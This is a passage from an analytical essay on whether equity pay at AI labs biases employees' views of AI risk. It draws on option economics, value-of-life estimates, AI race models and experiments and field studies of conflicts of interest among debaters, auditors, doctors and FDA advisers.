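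Oyer also made an exception for start-ups, whose options he described to Chang as "very strong incentives". The labs were start-ups not long ago, and their first employees each owned a larger fraction of a much smaller company. The habits those people formed and the positions they now hold could outlast the incentive.

### How options reward risk

An option is worth max(S − K, 0) at exercise, where S is the share price and K the exercise price. The holder gains from every rise above K but loses nothing more if the price falls further below it. She can therefore gain from a gamble that is bad for shareholders.

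Suppose a company's shares trade at $83 and it rushes out a product that is equally likely to raise the price to $120 or cut it to $30. The average outcome is $75, so shareholders lose an average of $8 a share. An employee whose options have an exercise price of $83 gains nothing if the share price stays the same. With the gamble, she gains $37 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average gain of $18.50 per option.

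If her exercise price is instead $2.91, the average for Anthropic's existing options, her option is worth $80.09 without the gamble. With it, the option is worth either $117.09 or $27.09, which averages $72.09, so she loses the same $8 as the shareholder. The reward for risk is therefore strongest for new staff with an exercise price close to the current share price, and has almost disappeared for the long-serving staff who are most likely to make important decisions. RSUs don't offer this reward because they have no exercise price.

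An employee with most of her wealth in one stock also has good reason to dislike gambles on it. In Oyer and Schaefer's example, the risk of holding options worth only $272,000 cost a fairly risk-tolerant manager $22,600 a year. A long-serving lab employee may well be less willing to risk her company's survival than a diversified outside investor.

### Trading survival for money

People accept small risks of death for money, for example when they take dangerous jobs at higher pay. Someone who thinks AI could kill her might therefore speed it up for money, though many people find that absurd. Governments use choices like these to calculate the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025. At that value, a person would pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000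 chance of death and, at the same rate, $142,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to AI. Using a value of $10 million, it calculates that an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk.

One per cent of a $44 million stake is $440,000, about three times the price of a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of death. Taken literally, this implies that the average Anthropic employee would accept that increase in her own risk if it made her shares 1 per cent more valuable.

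But the government's figure describes an average American, and richer people pay more for safety. If she spent $44 million evenly over 40 years, she would spend $1.1 million a year, about 20 times the average American's consumption. How much more she would pay to stay alive depends on how fast the value of life rises with income.

| Rise in the value of life for each 1% rise in consumption | Price of one percentage point of risk | Extra risk that $440,000 would offset |
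|---|---|---|
| None | $142,000 | 3.1 points |
| 0.5% | $635,000 | 0.7 points |
| 1% | $2.8 million | 0.15 points |
| 2% | $57 million | 0.008 points |

(The $57 million is more than she owns. It's a rate that applies to very small risks, not a sum she could pay.)

*The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) reports that American agencies typically assume the value people put on their lives rises by 0.4 to 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. On that assumption, she would refuse a full percentage point of risk for a 1 per cent gain in her stake but might accept half a point. Richer people would accept more risk for the same percentage gain, because their stakes grow faster than the value they put on their lives. The co-founder with $20 billion would price a point of risk at about $13 million and would accept 15 points for a 1 per cent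 gain. Few people would see themselves making that trade, so the assumption probably fails at such wealth.

Research on investors points to a much higher figure. Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to measure how quickly extra money loses its appeal. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction, and at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Financial studies often find a coefficient above 1. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, shows that the value of life should then rise at least that steeply with income, so at a coefficient of 2, a 1% rise in income would raise it by at least 2%. Estimates from labour and product markets put the increase at only 0.5% to 0.6%, a conflict Kaplow calls an anomaly. Those markets contain few people with $44 million,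 so I do not expect them to settle how lab employees weigh money against the risk of death.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies the same reasoning to society as a whole. In the model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because then a 1 per cent chance of losing everything cancels the 10 per cent gain. For an average American today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, society should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

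An employee who already consumes 20 times the average starts much closer to the stopping point. With a risk aversion of 1, a year of her life is worth nine times her annual consumption, and she would want to stop after ten years. With a risk aversion of 2, she would want to stop at once. No amount of money could then persuade her to accept one more percentage point of risk, because even infinite wealth would raise her satisfaction by less than 1 per cent.

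Jones finds that if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the one-off risk worth taking at a risk aversion of 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. A rich employee who hopes that AI will cure diseases therefore has a strong selfish reason to want speed that doesn't come from her shares.

### Racing when winning is a bad bet

These trades assume that holding back would make the employee safer, but it may barely do so if rival labs carry on. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit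 a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose, for example, that winning safely is worth 100 to a lab, that every lab loses 200 in a catastrophe, and that AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. A lab with no rivals would expect to gain 60 from winning safely and lose 80 from a catastrophe, a net loss of 20, so it wouldn't build AGI. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a lab that stays out expects to lose 80. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose 50. Both labs therefore race and expect to lose 50 each, although they would lose nothing if neither built AGI.

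An employee can reason the same way about her job. If the lab would replace her and carry on, then if she resigns she gives up her unvested shares and is hardly any safer. She can, without contradiction, fear AGI, work on it and support rules that would slow every lab down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what drives AI labs to race. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. In the model, the contest over who wins supplies more than nine-tenths of the pressure needed to explain the racing speed. The rest comes from the desire for earlier profits and each lab's neglect of the danger to its rivals.

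Gan chose the strength of that contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The 18 months and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model therefore shows what would have to drive such a race, but it doesn't measure how strong the contest is. If Gan is roughly right, though, it matters that employees hold shares in only one lab, because someone with equal stakes in all three would not care which won.

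Fear of disaster can also restrain firms that care only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. A firm that runs ahead of safety knowledge exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, a firm that gets too far ahead pauses. At levels in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since one can build a large lead before the other responds.

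This model assumes that firms know how great the danger is, but real labs depend on their employees' estimates. If equity biases those estimates downward, a lab could keep racing when better-informed owners would pause to protect their own profits.

### Believing what pays

Economists usually assume that people want accurate beliefs because accuracy helps them make good decisions. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Mindful Economics* (2016), add that people value some beliefs for their own sake. Someone who expects to be rich and to do good enjoys that prospect now. She can protect this belief by avoiding unwelcome information, explaining bad news away, or acting in ways that reassure her about her own motives. She makes worse decisions as a result, and how much this harms her depends on how much her decisions matter.

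Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would halve the company's value after release. An employee with $44 million in shares then faces an expected loss of $2.2 million from the release. If she convinces herself that there is no flaw, she stops worrying, but she may also support a release that she should have opposed. That mistake costs her $2.2 million on average if she alone decides, but only $2,200 if she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding. If peace of mind is worth $22,000 to her, she gains from deceiving herself when her influence is that small, but loses heavily when the decision is hers alone.

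The same free-rider problem that makes equity a weak influence on most employees' actions may make it a strong influence on their beliefs. One employee's mistaken belief may matter little, but a lab's decisions draw on the views of thousands of people, and the few who decide rely on their colleagues to tell them what could go wrong.

Restrictions on selling could make the bias worse. An investor who can sell at any time profits from recognising bad news early, but an employee in a lock-up can't sell, so recognising it worries her without benefiting her financially.

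Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) explains how denial can spread. If colleagues take a danger seriously, they will probably deal with it, and an employee can admit the danger without much distress. If they ignore it and press on, they make the outcome worse for her too, and admitting the danger means facing a large loss that she can't prevent. She then has more reason to join them in denial, though this pressure disappears if their optimism does her no harm. Through this mechanism, two labs with the same pay and evidence could settle into opposite habits, one realistic and one complacent.

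These models don't specify how much people will give up to hold a comfortable belief, so they can't predict the size of the bias, which laboratory experiments can measure more directly. Beliefs can also be comforting for reasons other than money. A safety researcher may like to believe that the danger is great and her work essential, which would bias her in the opposite direction.

Optimistic employees may also have been optimistic before they joined. Oyer and Schaefer calculate that a somewhat risk-averse person who expects the stock to rise by 25 per cent a year would prefer options to cash that would cost the company the same at 205 of the 216 companies they studied. Someone who expects 10 per cent would often prefer the cash. Equity pay therefore attracts people who already believe in the company, and this selection effect could produce a confident workforce even if equity doesn't change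 what employees believe.

### Speaking out

An employee who warns the public about her lab bears a private cost for a benefit she shares with everyone. If the warning lowers the share price by 1 per cent, the average employee loses $440,000. Her colleagues together lose about $2.3 billion, which gives them a reason to discourage her even if they agree with her.

The risk of dismissal can matter more to her than the fall in the share price. The imaginary engineer had about $31 million in unvested gains on the day of Anthropic's listing. A 10 per cent chance of dismissal would cost her $3.1 million on average, seven times the average employee's loss from the fall. Anonymity would protect her from dismissal but not from the fall. Theory therefore predicts the most silence among people with large unvested holdings, especially when managers could easily trace a warning to them.

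Theory also predicts that employees who want to speak out but also protect their wealth will talk about the dangers of AI in general and say little about their own employer. A call for rules that bind every lab costs shareholders much less than a warning about one lab, which can drive that lab's customers to its rivals.

### Leaving

Retention is one of the reasons Oyer and Schaefer find convincing for giving options to ordinary staff. Oyer's *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* explains why shares may keep people better than a promise of cash later. When an industry booms, rivals offer more money, but the employee's unvested options also rise in value, so the company doesn't have to renegotiate her pay whenever another offer arrives. This should work particularly well in AI, where the same boom has lifted both share prices and job offers. Unvested options hold back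 an employee who wants to leave for reasons of conscience as firmly as one who wants a higher salary.

Unvested equity discourages people from resigning, but vested wealth should make resigning easier. Suppose two employees would each forfeit $10 million by resigning, and one has $1 million of other wealth while the other has $50 million. The loss would hurt the poorer employee about 13 times as much if both have a relative risk aversion of 1, and about 270 times as much if both have a relative risk aversion of 2. Equity should therefore discourage resignation most in employees' first few years and less as they vest and sell, unless the company keeps making large new grants.

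Resigning removes only part of the conflict of interest. A former employee who still owns vested shares loses money if her criticism lowers the share price, so people who have both left and sold their shares have the least financial reason to stay silent.

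## Laboratory experiments on money and belief

If a survey found Anthropic's shareholders more optimistic than outsiders, it would be weak evidence that owning equity makes people optimistic, because equity pay also attracts optimists. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to groups that gain from different answers. If the groups see the same evidence, any systematic difference between their beliefs must come from what they stand to gain.

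### Taking a side

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published the best-known of these experiments in 1995. In it, 94 pairs of students read the same file on a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Each also privately predicted how much a judge would award, up to $100,000, and earned a small bonus for coming close. When students learned their side before reading the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only after reading, the difference was about $7,000, and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle.

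Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively, which leaves open why they do so. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, objects that students who were about to bargain may have concentrated on the arguments for their own side and remembered those best, whatever they hoped the judge would decide. If so, a lab's spokesman on a fixed salary would become as biased as one who owns shares.

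Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set aside their loyalty to one side when they are paid to be impartial. They ran a mock sale of a company with 112 people, half of them buyers and sellers and half their agents. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

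Some agents received a fixed $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped for up to $10 of future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. Even agents on the fixed fee leaned towards their client, and so did agents in a further experiment with 112 new people, where every agent received $9. Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to a client influenced private beliefs more than money did. But the experiment that varied pay had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The results do show that representing a client can bias people who gain nothing from the client's success, so employees might still believe their lab's arguments too readily if it stopped paying them in shares.

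The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. An employee who says she has allowed for the influence of her shares may be sincere and still have allowed far too little.

Professional experience didn't remove the bias either. Moore and colleagues gave five difficult cases to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Years in the job made no difference. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from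 Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and because the title of the consent form mentioned bias. The cases were also hypothetical, so the auditors had no real client to lose.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied the same question by surveying 473 debaters at four international debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. After 15 minutes of preparation and just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely various factual statements were to be true, and they could win a cash prize for accuracy. In a debate on free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement concerned the share of Britons who thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

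The two sides' estimates of the facts differed by 7 percentage points on average, with each side leaning towards what helped its case. They also differed by 6 points on how likely one side was to win the same debate in other rooms, where the debater's own skill couldn't affect the result. Before the debate, the way they divided money between charities hardly changed. After an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, they still differed by about 5 points on the facts and 8 on the likely winner.

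More experienced and more successful debaters showed less bias about facts, but no less confidence in their side. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters scored higher when their beliefs matched the side they drew. A company that promotes persuasive people could therefore have sincere believers in senior posts, whether or not it pays them in shares.

### Money without a side

In Mayraz's experiment, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices, adapted from real stock prices, and predicted a later price. The experiment involved no client and no argument. In most sessions, "farmers" earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the final price exceeded £4,000, and "bakers" earned £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell short of £16,000. All could also earn a bonus for accurate predictions.

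Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers on average, although both groups saw the same charts and could not influence the price. Cautious farmers had a reason to forecast low prices instead, since their bonus would then arrive when their wheat earned little. The £452 gap excludes 13 students who admitted shading their forecasts, and it falls to £390 when they are included.

Some models of motivated belief predict that people deceive themselves less when mistakes cost them more money. The model Mayraz tested predicts that a bonus five times as large will cut the bias to a fifth. When Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5, the gap rose from £298 to £645, though the increase could easily be due to chance. Schwardmann and colleagues raised their accuracy prize from €5 to €50 and found no clear reduction either.

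These tests are weaker than they look, because small errors cost participants so little. Suppose a student's honest uncertainty about the wheat price had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) of £2,000. Shifting her forecast by £226, half the gap between farmers and bakers, would reduce her expected bonus by less than 4p, even at the highest rate. Someone whose savings or life depend on a belief may take much more care to get it right.

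Uncertainty had a clearer effect. The gap between farmers and bakers was £635 on the six charts where students felt least confident, compared with £269 on the other six. Kai Barron (2021) gave people a financial interest in which of two states was true, then showed them signals of known reliability. Participants gave good and bad news about equal weight, and on average revised their estimates much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, prescribes. This null result may be partly because a signal with a stated error rate leaves less room for interpretation than a price chart.

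Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu argued in 1995 that earlier experiments had found wishful betting rather than wishful thinking. People bet more on the outcomes they wanted, but the probabilities they stated showed no bias. A lab employee could likewise give an honest estimate of the danger and still vote for a release that her estimate doesn't justify.

The experiments are easier to compare if each gap is divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers.

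| What chance decided | People compared | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent for buyer or seller, varied pay (Moore and colleagues) | 56 | $7.8 million | 1.2 |
| Agent for buyer or seller, fixed pay (same) | 56 | $5.2 million | 1.0 |
| Auditor's imagined client (same) | 130 | 8 points | 0.4 |
| Gain from high or low prices (Mayraz) | 132 | £452 | 0.3 |
| Side in a debate, factual beliefs (Schwardmann and colleagues) | 473 | 7 points | about 0.25 |

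The largest effects come from the smallest samples, which is a reason to distrust them. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effects they found are about 21 per cent of the average in comparable laboratory studies. They suggest that laboratory researchers may have chosen unusually divisive topics, or that journals may have published mainly striking results. The smaller effects in the table are probably more reliable.

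Even a small bias can matter when a decision is close. Under the earlier assumptions about the cost of an accident, a shareholder should support a shared six-month delay if she puts the chance of an accident at 14 per cent or more. Suppose her unbiased estimate is 16 per cent. A bias of 3.5 percentage points, half the gap between the debaters, would lower it to 12.5 per cent, and she would oppose the delay. If her unbiased estimate were 40 per cent, she would still support the delay with the same bias.

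### Knowing the reward before seeing the evidence

The lawsuit experiment suggests that the order in which people learn things matters, and Uri Gneezy and colleagues found the same with money in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission if they picked a particular one. They recommended that investment more often if they heard about the commission before examining the investments than if they heard afterwards. Advisers who know about the commission from the start can look for reasons to prefer the investment that earns it, whereas those who have already judged the other investment to be better must knowingly give bad advice to collect the money.

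Lab employees are nearly always in the worse position, because they know what they own before they see any test results. A reviewer who judged results without knowing which company's model produced them would be much more like the advisers who formed an opinion first.

After hearing a hospital's staff object to a new policy on conflicts of interest, George Loewenstein and others ran an experiment on how professionals judge such rules for their own field and for another. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, doctors were biased when judging rules for their own profession, and financial planners were even more so. Doctors may also know of real drawbacks that a rule would have in medicine, so self-interest need not explain the whole difference. AI researchers who object to a rule for AI labs may likewise be biased, well informed or both.

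### Disclosing the conflict

An AI lab employee who comments on regulation can disclose her shares and let readers take them into account. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on this kind of disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse.

In one experiment, advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested values to people who had seen the jars only briefly and earned money for guessing correctly. Advisers who also earned money when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the guessers knew about this incentive. Those guessers discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the advisers' bias.

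Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two explanations for why advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. An adviser may exaggerate to offset how much she expects her audience to discount her advice, or she may feel that the warning has given her moral permission to exaggerate. Both explanations involve advisers who know they are exaggerating. An AI researcher who sincerely believes that her lab is careful has less reason to exaggerate after disclosing her shares, although her readers may still trust her too much.

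Disclosure works better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review the disagreement and note that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harm in some studies, but they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the original study, so he has a stake in this argument, but the objection seems fair for conflicts in which the adviser believes what she says.

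In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Prominent researchers also care about their reputations, but it can take years to learn whether a reassuring forecast about AI was wrong.

### From students to AI researchers

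These experiments involved a few dollars or pounds, and nobody knows how the bias grows when the sums are much larger. In two of Mayraz's twelve sessions, the amount of money that depended on the wheat price was half as large. The gap between farmers and bakers was £260 in those sessions and £495 in the rest, but there were too few students to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

In Mayraz's own model, the bias would grow quickly with the stakes. The model makes a person's belief in an outcome s proportional to p(s) × e^(ψf(s)), where p(s) is the probability she would assign if she had nothing to gain or lose, f(s) is what she receives if s happens, and ψ is her degree of optimism. With an unbiased uncertainty of £2,000, the observed gap implies a ψ of about 0.06 per pound. The prospect of losing £100 would then cut the odds she gives to bad news nearly 300-fold. People do accept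 worse news than that, so the formula can't hold in this simple form far beyond small sums. (Mayraz assumes that satisfaction rises in proportion to money only for small amounts.) A $44 million stake probably biases people more than a $10 one, but by far less than four million times as much.

Mayraz found more bias where uncertainty was greater, so the bias should also be larger at AI labs. Whether a future model would escape human control is much more uncertain than next month's wheat price. Lab staff also decide which tests to run and which odd results to pursue, whereas the students could not choose the evidence they saw.

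Time probably makes this bias worse. An employee can spend years defending one company among colleagues who own the same shares, whereas a debater may argue the opposite side in the next round. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing how far. An hour-long experiment can't show how large such a bias becomes after three years, or whether people eventually correct it.

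Feedback should reduce employees' bias on the questions where they receive it. Engineers soon find out whether their code works, and outside testers can contradict a lab's claims about a model within weeks. Feedback on rare disasters is much less informative. A lab could release ten models without serious harm and still have badly underestimated the danger of the eleventh. The bias should therefore be smallest on questions such as whether a model will pass next week's test, and largest on whether AI could cause a catastrophe within a decade.

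Employees also have far more to lose from being wrong than a student who misses a £5 bonus, especially if they think AI might kill them. That could make them more careful than any participant in these experiments, at least if they have real influence over the outcome.

Taking a side can also shift a person's beliefs against her financial interest. A safety researcher whose job is to find dangers is like a debater assigned to argue against release, even if she owns as many shares as the people who want to launch. None of these experiments set a person's role against her financial interest, so they don't show which would have the stronger effect.

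## Field studies of doctors and scientists with financial stakes

Doctors and medical researchers resemble AI lab staff more closely than students in an experiment do, because they have years of training, a duty to people who rely on their judgment, and sometimes a lot of money at stake. But these stakes aren't assigned at random. Companies choose whom to pay and doctors choose what to buy, so doctors with a financial stake may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

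### Owning the equipment

American law generally forbids doctors to refer patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, to businesses the doctors own. Services within a doctor's own practice are exempt, and some urology groups have used this exception to buy equipment for intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), a well-paid treatment for prostate cancer. Jean Mitchell, an economist at Georgetown University, used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2010 to compare 35 of these groups with 35 similar groups that owned no such equipment.

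NEJM Journal Watch reports that urology groups that became owners of intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) services increased their use of IMRT from 13.1 to 32.3 per cent, while use by non-owning groups rose from 14.3 to 15.6 per cent. The owners' increase was 17.9 percentage points larger, or 16.4 points after statistical adjustment. If ownership caused all of that difference, about half of the owners' IMRT patients would otherwise have had a different treatment or none. Mitchell also matched 11 of the owning groups with urologists employed at major cancer centres. Use rose from 9 to 42 per cent among those owners and stayed at 8 per cent at the centres.

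Owners used other treatments less as they used IMRT more, according to The ASCO Post's *Urologist Ownership of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Services Significantly Increases Use of Treatment*. So they were mostly changing which treatment a patient got. Mitchell didn't judge whether IMRT was right for each patient, though, and MDedge gives her two other possible explanations. A practice can spend $2 million on setting up IMRT, so some owners may have been trying to recover their costs, and others may have bought the equipment because they sincerely thought it was better for patients. (Mitchell said the evidence showed it was no better than the alternatives.)

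A practice that already plans to do more of a procedure has a good reason to buy the equipment, so ownership may not cause the higher volume. *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume*, a study of orthopaedic practices, raises this objection to most earlier research on doctors who own scanners. Mitchell's before-and-after comparison removes fixed differences between the groups, but not the effect of a change of plan that led to the purchase. Her study was partly funded by the American Society for Radiation Oncology, whose members compete with urologists for the work she examined. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the financial interests of a study's sponsors warrant the same caution as those of doctors.

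Even if the whole increase was due to ownership, lab equity should have a weaker direct effect on decisions. Suppose a practice with ten partners makes $10,000 in profit on each IMRT patient. Each partner gains $1,000 whenever one of them recommends it. The average Anthropic employee, who owns 1/34,000 of the company, would have to add $34 million to its value to gain as much.

### Before and after a payment

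Most payments to doctors are much smaller than an owner's profits. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, linked 63,524 payments by drug companies to the prescriptions of 279,669 doctors. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who ate a single meal promoting one of four drugs prescribed that drug more often than other doctors, with odds ratios from 1.18 to 2.18.

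An odds ratio compares odds, p/(1 − p), rather than probabilities. The cholesterol drug rosuvastatin made up 8.8 per cent of prescriptions in its class, and an odds ratio of 1.18 would raise that share to 10.2 per cent. The antidepressant desvenlafaxine had the highest odds ratio, 2.18, but it was prescribed so rarely that its share would rise only from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent.

DeJong and colleagues claimed only an association between meals and prescriptions. They had to be careful because they counted meals from August to December 2013 but prescriptions from the whole year, so some of the prescriptions linked to an October meal had been written in March. A company that sends its sales staff to doctors who already like its drug would produce the same pattern even if the meals changed nothing.

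Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller dealt with this problem in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2021) by comparing each doctor's prescribing before and after a payment. Before the payments, prescribing followed similar trends among doctors who would be paid and those who wouldn't. Afterwards, the paid doctors prescribed more of the company's drug. They also moved to slightly less effective drugs, but the difference was probably too small to matter to patients. When five major drugs lost their patents, paid doctors switched patients to the cheaper generic versions just as quickly as unpaid doctors.

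*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* shows how much the choice of method can matter. It matched 102,590 doctors on their characteristics. Those who received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 had 57.8 more claims for it in 2017 than those who received none. But their claims had risen by only 2.4 more than the other group's since 2016, about 4 per cent of the first figure.

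The larger number almost certainly exaggerates the effect of the payments, because it includes every earlier difference between the doctors that the matching missed. The smaller number may be too low. A doctor paid in 2016 could have increased her prescriptions that year, or after a dinner in 2014, and the comparison would count that increase as part of her starting point. The same problem would affect a study of lab staff that began after they received their shares.

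The first contact may also matter more than later ones. A meta-analysis, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, describes a study of general practitioners in which a first visit from a sales representative was associated with 2.39 times the odds of preferring the company's drug. A second visit added to the effect, but a third made no significant difference. However, the representatives may have first visited the doctors most likely to agree.

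Doctors may not notice this influence. The review *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* reports that doctors prescribed two of a company's drugs about three times as often after an all-expenses-paid trip to its symposium, though they insisted that the trip had made no difference.

### Published judgments

Much of what a lab employee produces is closer to a research paper than to a prescription. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., Cochrane, 2017) combined 75 papers on medical research funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, for example, about 67 per cent of sponsored studies would.

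The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). The bias must therefore come from choices these checks don't cover. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a favourable measure of success or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies, so some of the bias came from how researchers interpreted their findings. An AI lab that runs its own safety tests has the same opportunities, even if every test is technically sound. But the reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality, and sponsored trials may have more favourable results simply because companies choose drugs that are more likely to work.

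The associations are far stronger in opinion pieces and reviews, where authors have more freedom. In the 1990s doctors disagreed about the safety of calcium-channel antagonists, a group of heart and blood-pressure drugs. *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (Stelfox et al., 1998) found that 96 per cent of authors who supported their use had financial ties to the drugs' makers, compared with 60 per cent of neutral authors and 37 per cent of critics.

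In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. These ties predicted a review's conclusion even after Barnes and Bero controlled for its quality, topic, date and peer-review status. The evidence of harm was already strong by 1998, so this is an example of experts with ties to an industry being collectively wrong for years.

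### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective. These votes are probably the closest medical equivalent of a release decision at an AI lab. Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011 in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014).

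Members with a financial tie only to the drug's sponsor were more likely to vote for it than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If 60 per cent of members without ties voted in favour, about 69 per cent of those tied only to the sponsor would. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97, which would mean 88 per cent voting in favour, compared with 60 per cent of members without ties.

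*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) also found that committee members who owned part of the sponsor, but of no competitor, were more likely to vote in the sponsor's favour. Nearly all AI lab employees likewise own part of their own company but of no competitor. Google DeepMind's staff are a partial exception because Alphabet owns a stake in Anthropic.

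The difference between the estimates for exclusive and shared ties, 1.49 and 1.16, may be due to chance. If the two estimates are independent, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the true effects were the same. Pham-Kanter also examined many kinds of tie, and the largest of many estimates is usually somewhat too high. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence on whether financial ties affect members' votes.

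Even if the bias is real, it could have changed few committee decisions. At the median meeting, about 13 per cent of the people had a conflict of interest. If each was 9 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the committee's overall support would rise by just over 1 point. At an AI lab, almost everyone at a meeting owns shares, so the same individual bias would raise the group's support by nearly 9 points, and few people without shares would be there to notice it.

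### Whether companies pay those who already agree

Companies have little reason to pay their critics, so the experts they pay may have agreed with them all along. This probably explains much of the evidence linking payment to agreement with the company. The link tends to be strongest where the company had the most say over who spoke.

| Who gave the judgment | Financial tie | Odds ratio for a favourable judgment |
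|---|---|---|
| Doctors prescribing a drug (DeJong and colleagues) | One meal | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| FDA committee members (Pham-Kanter) | Any tie to the sponsor alone | 1.5 |
| Public speakers at FDA meetings (Gentilini and colleagues) | Any disclosed conflict | 3.0 to 6.1 |
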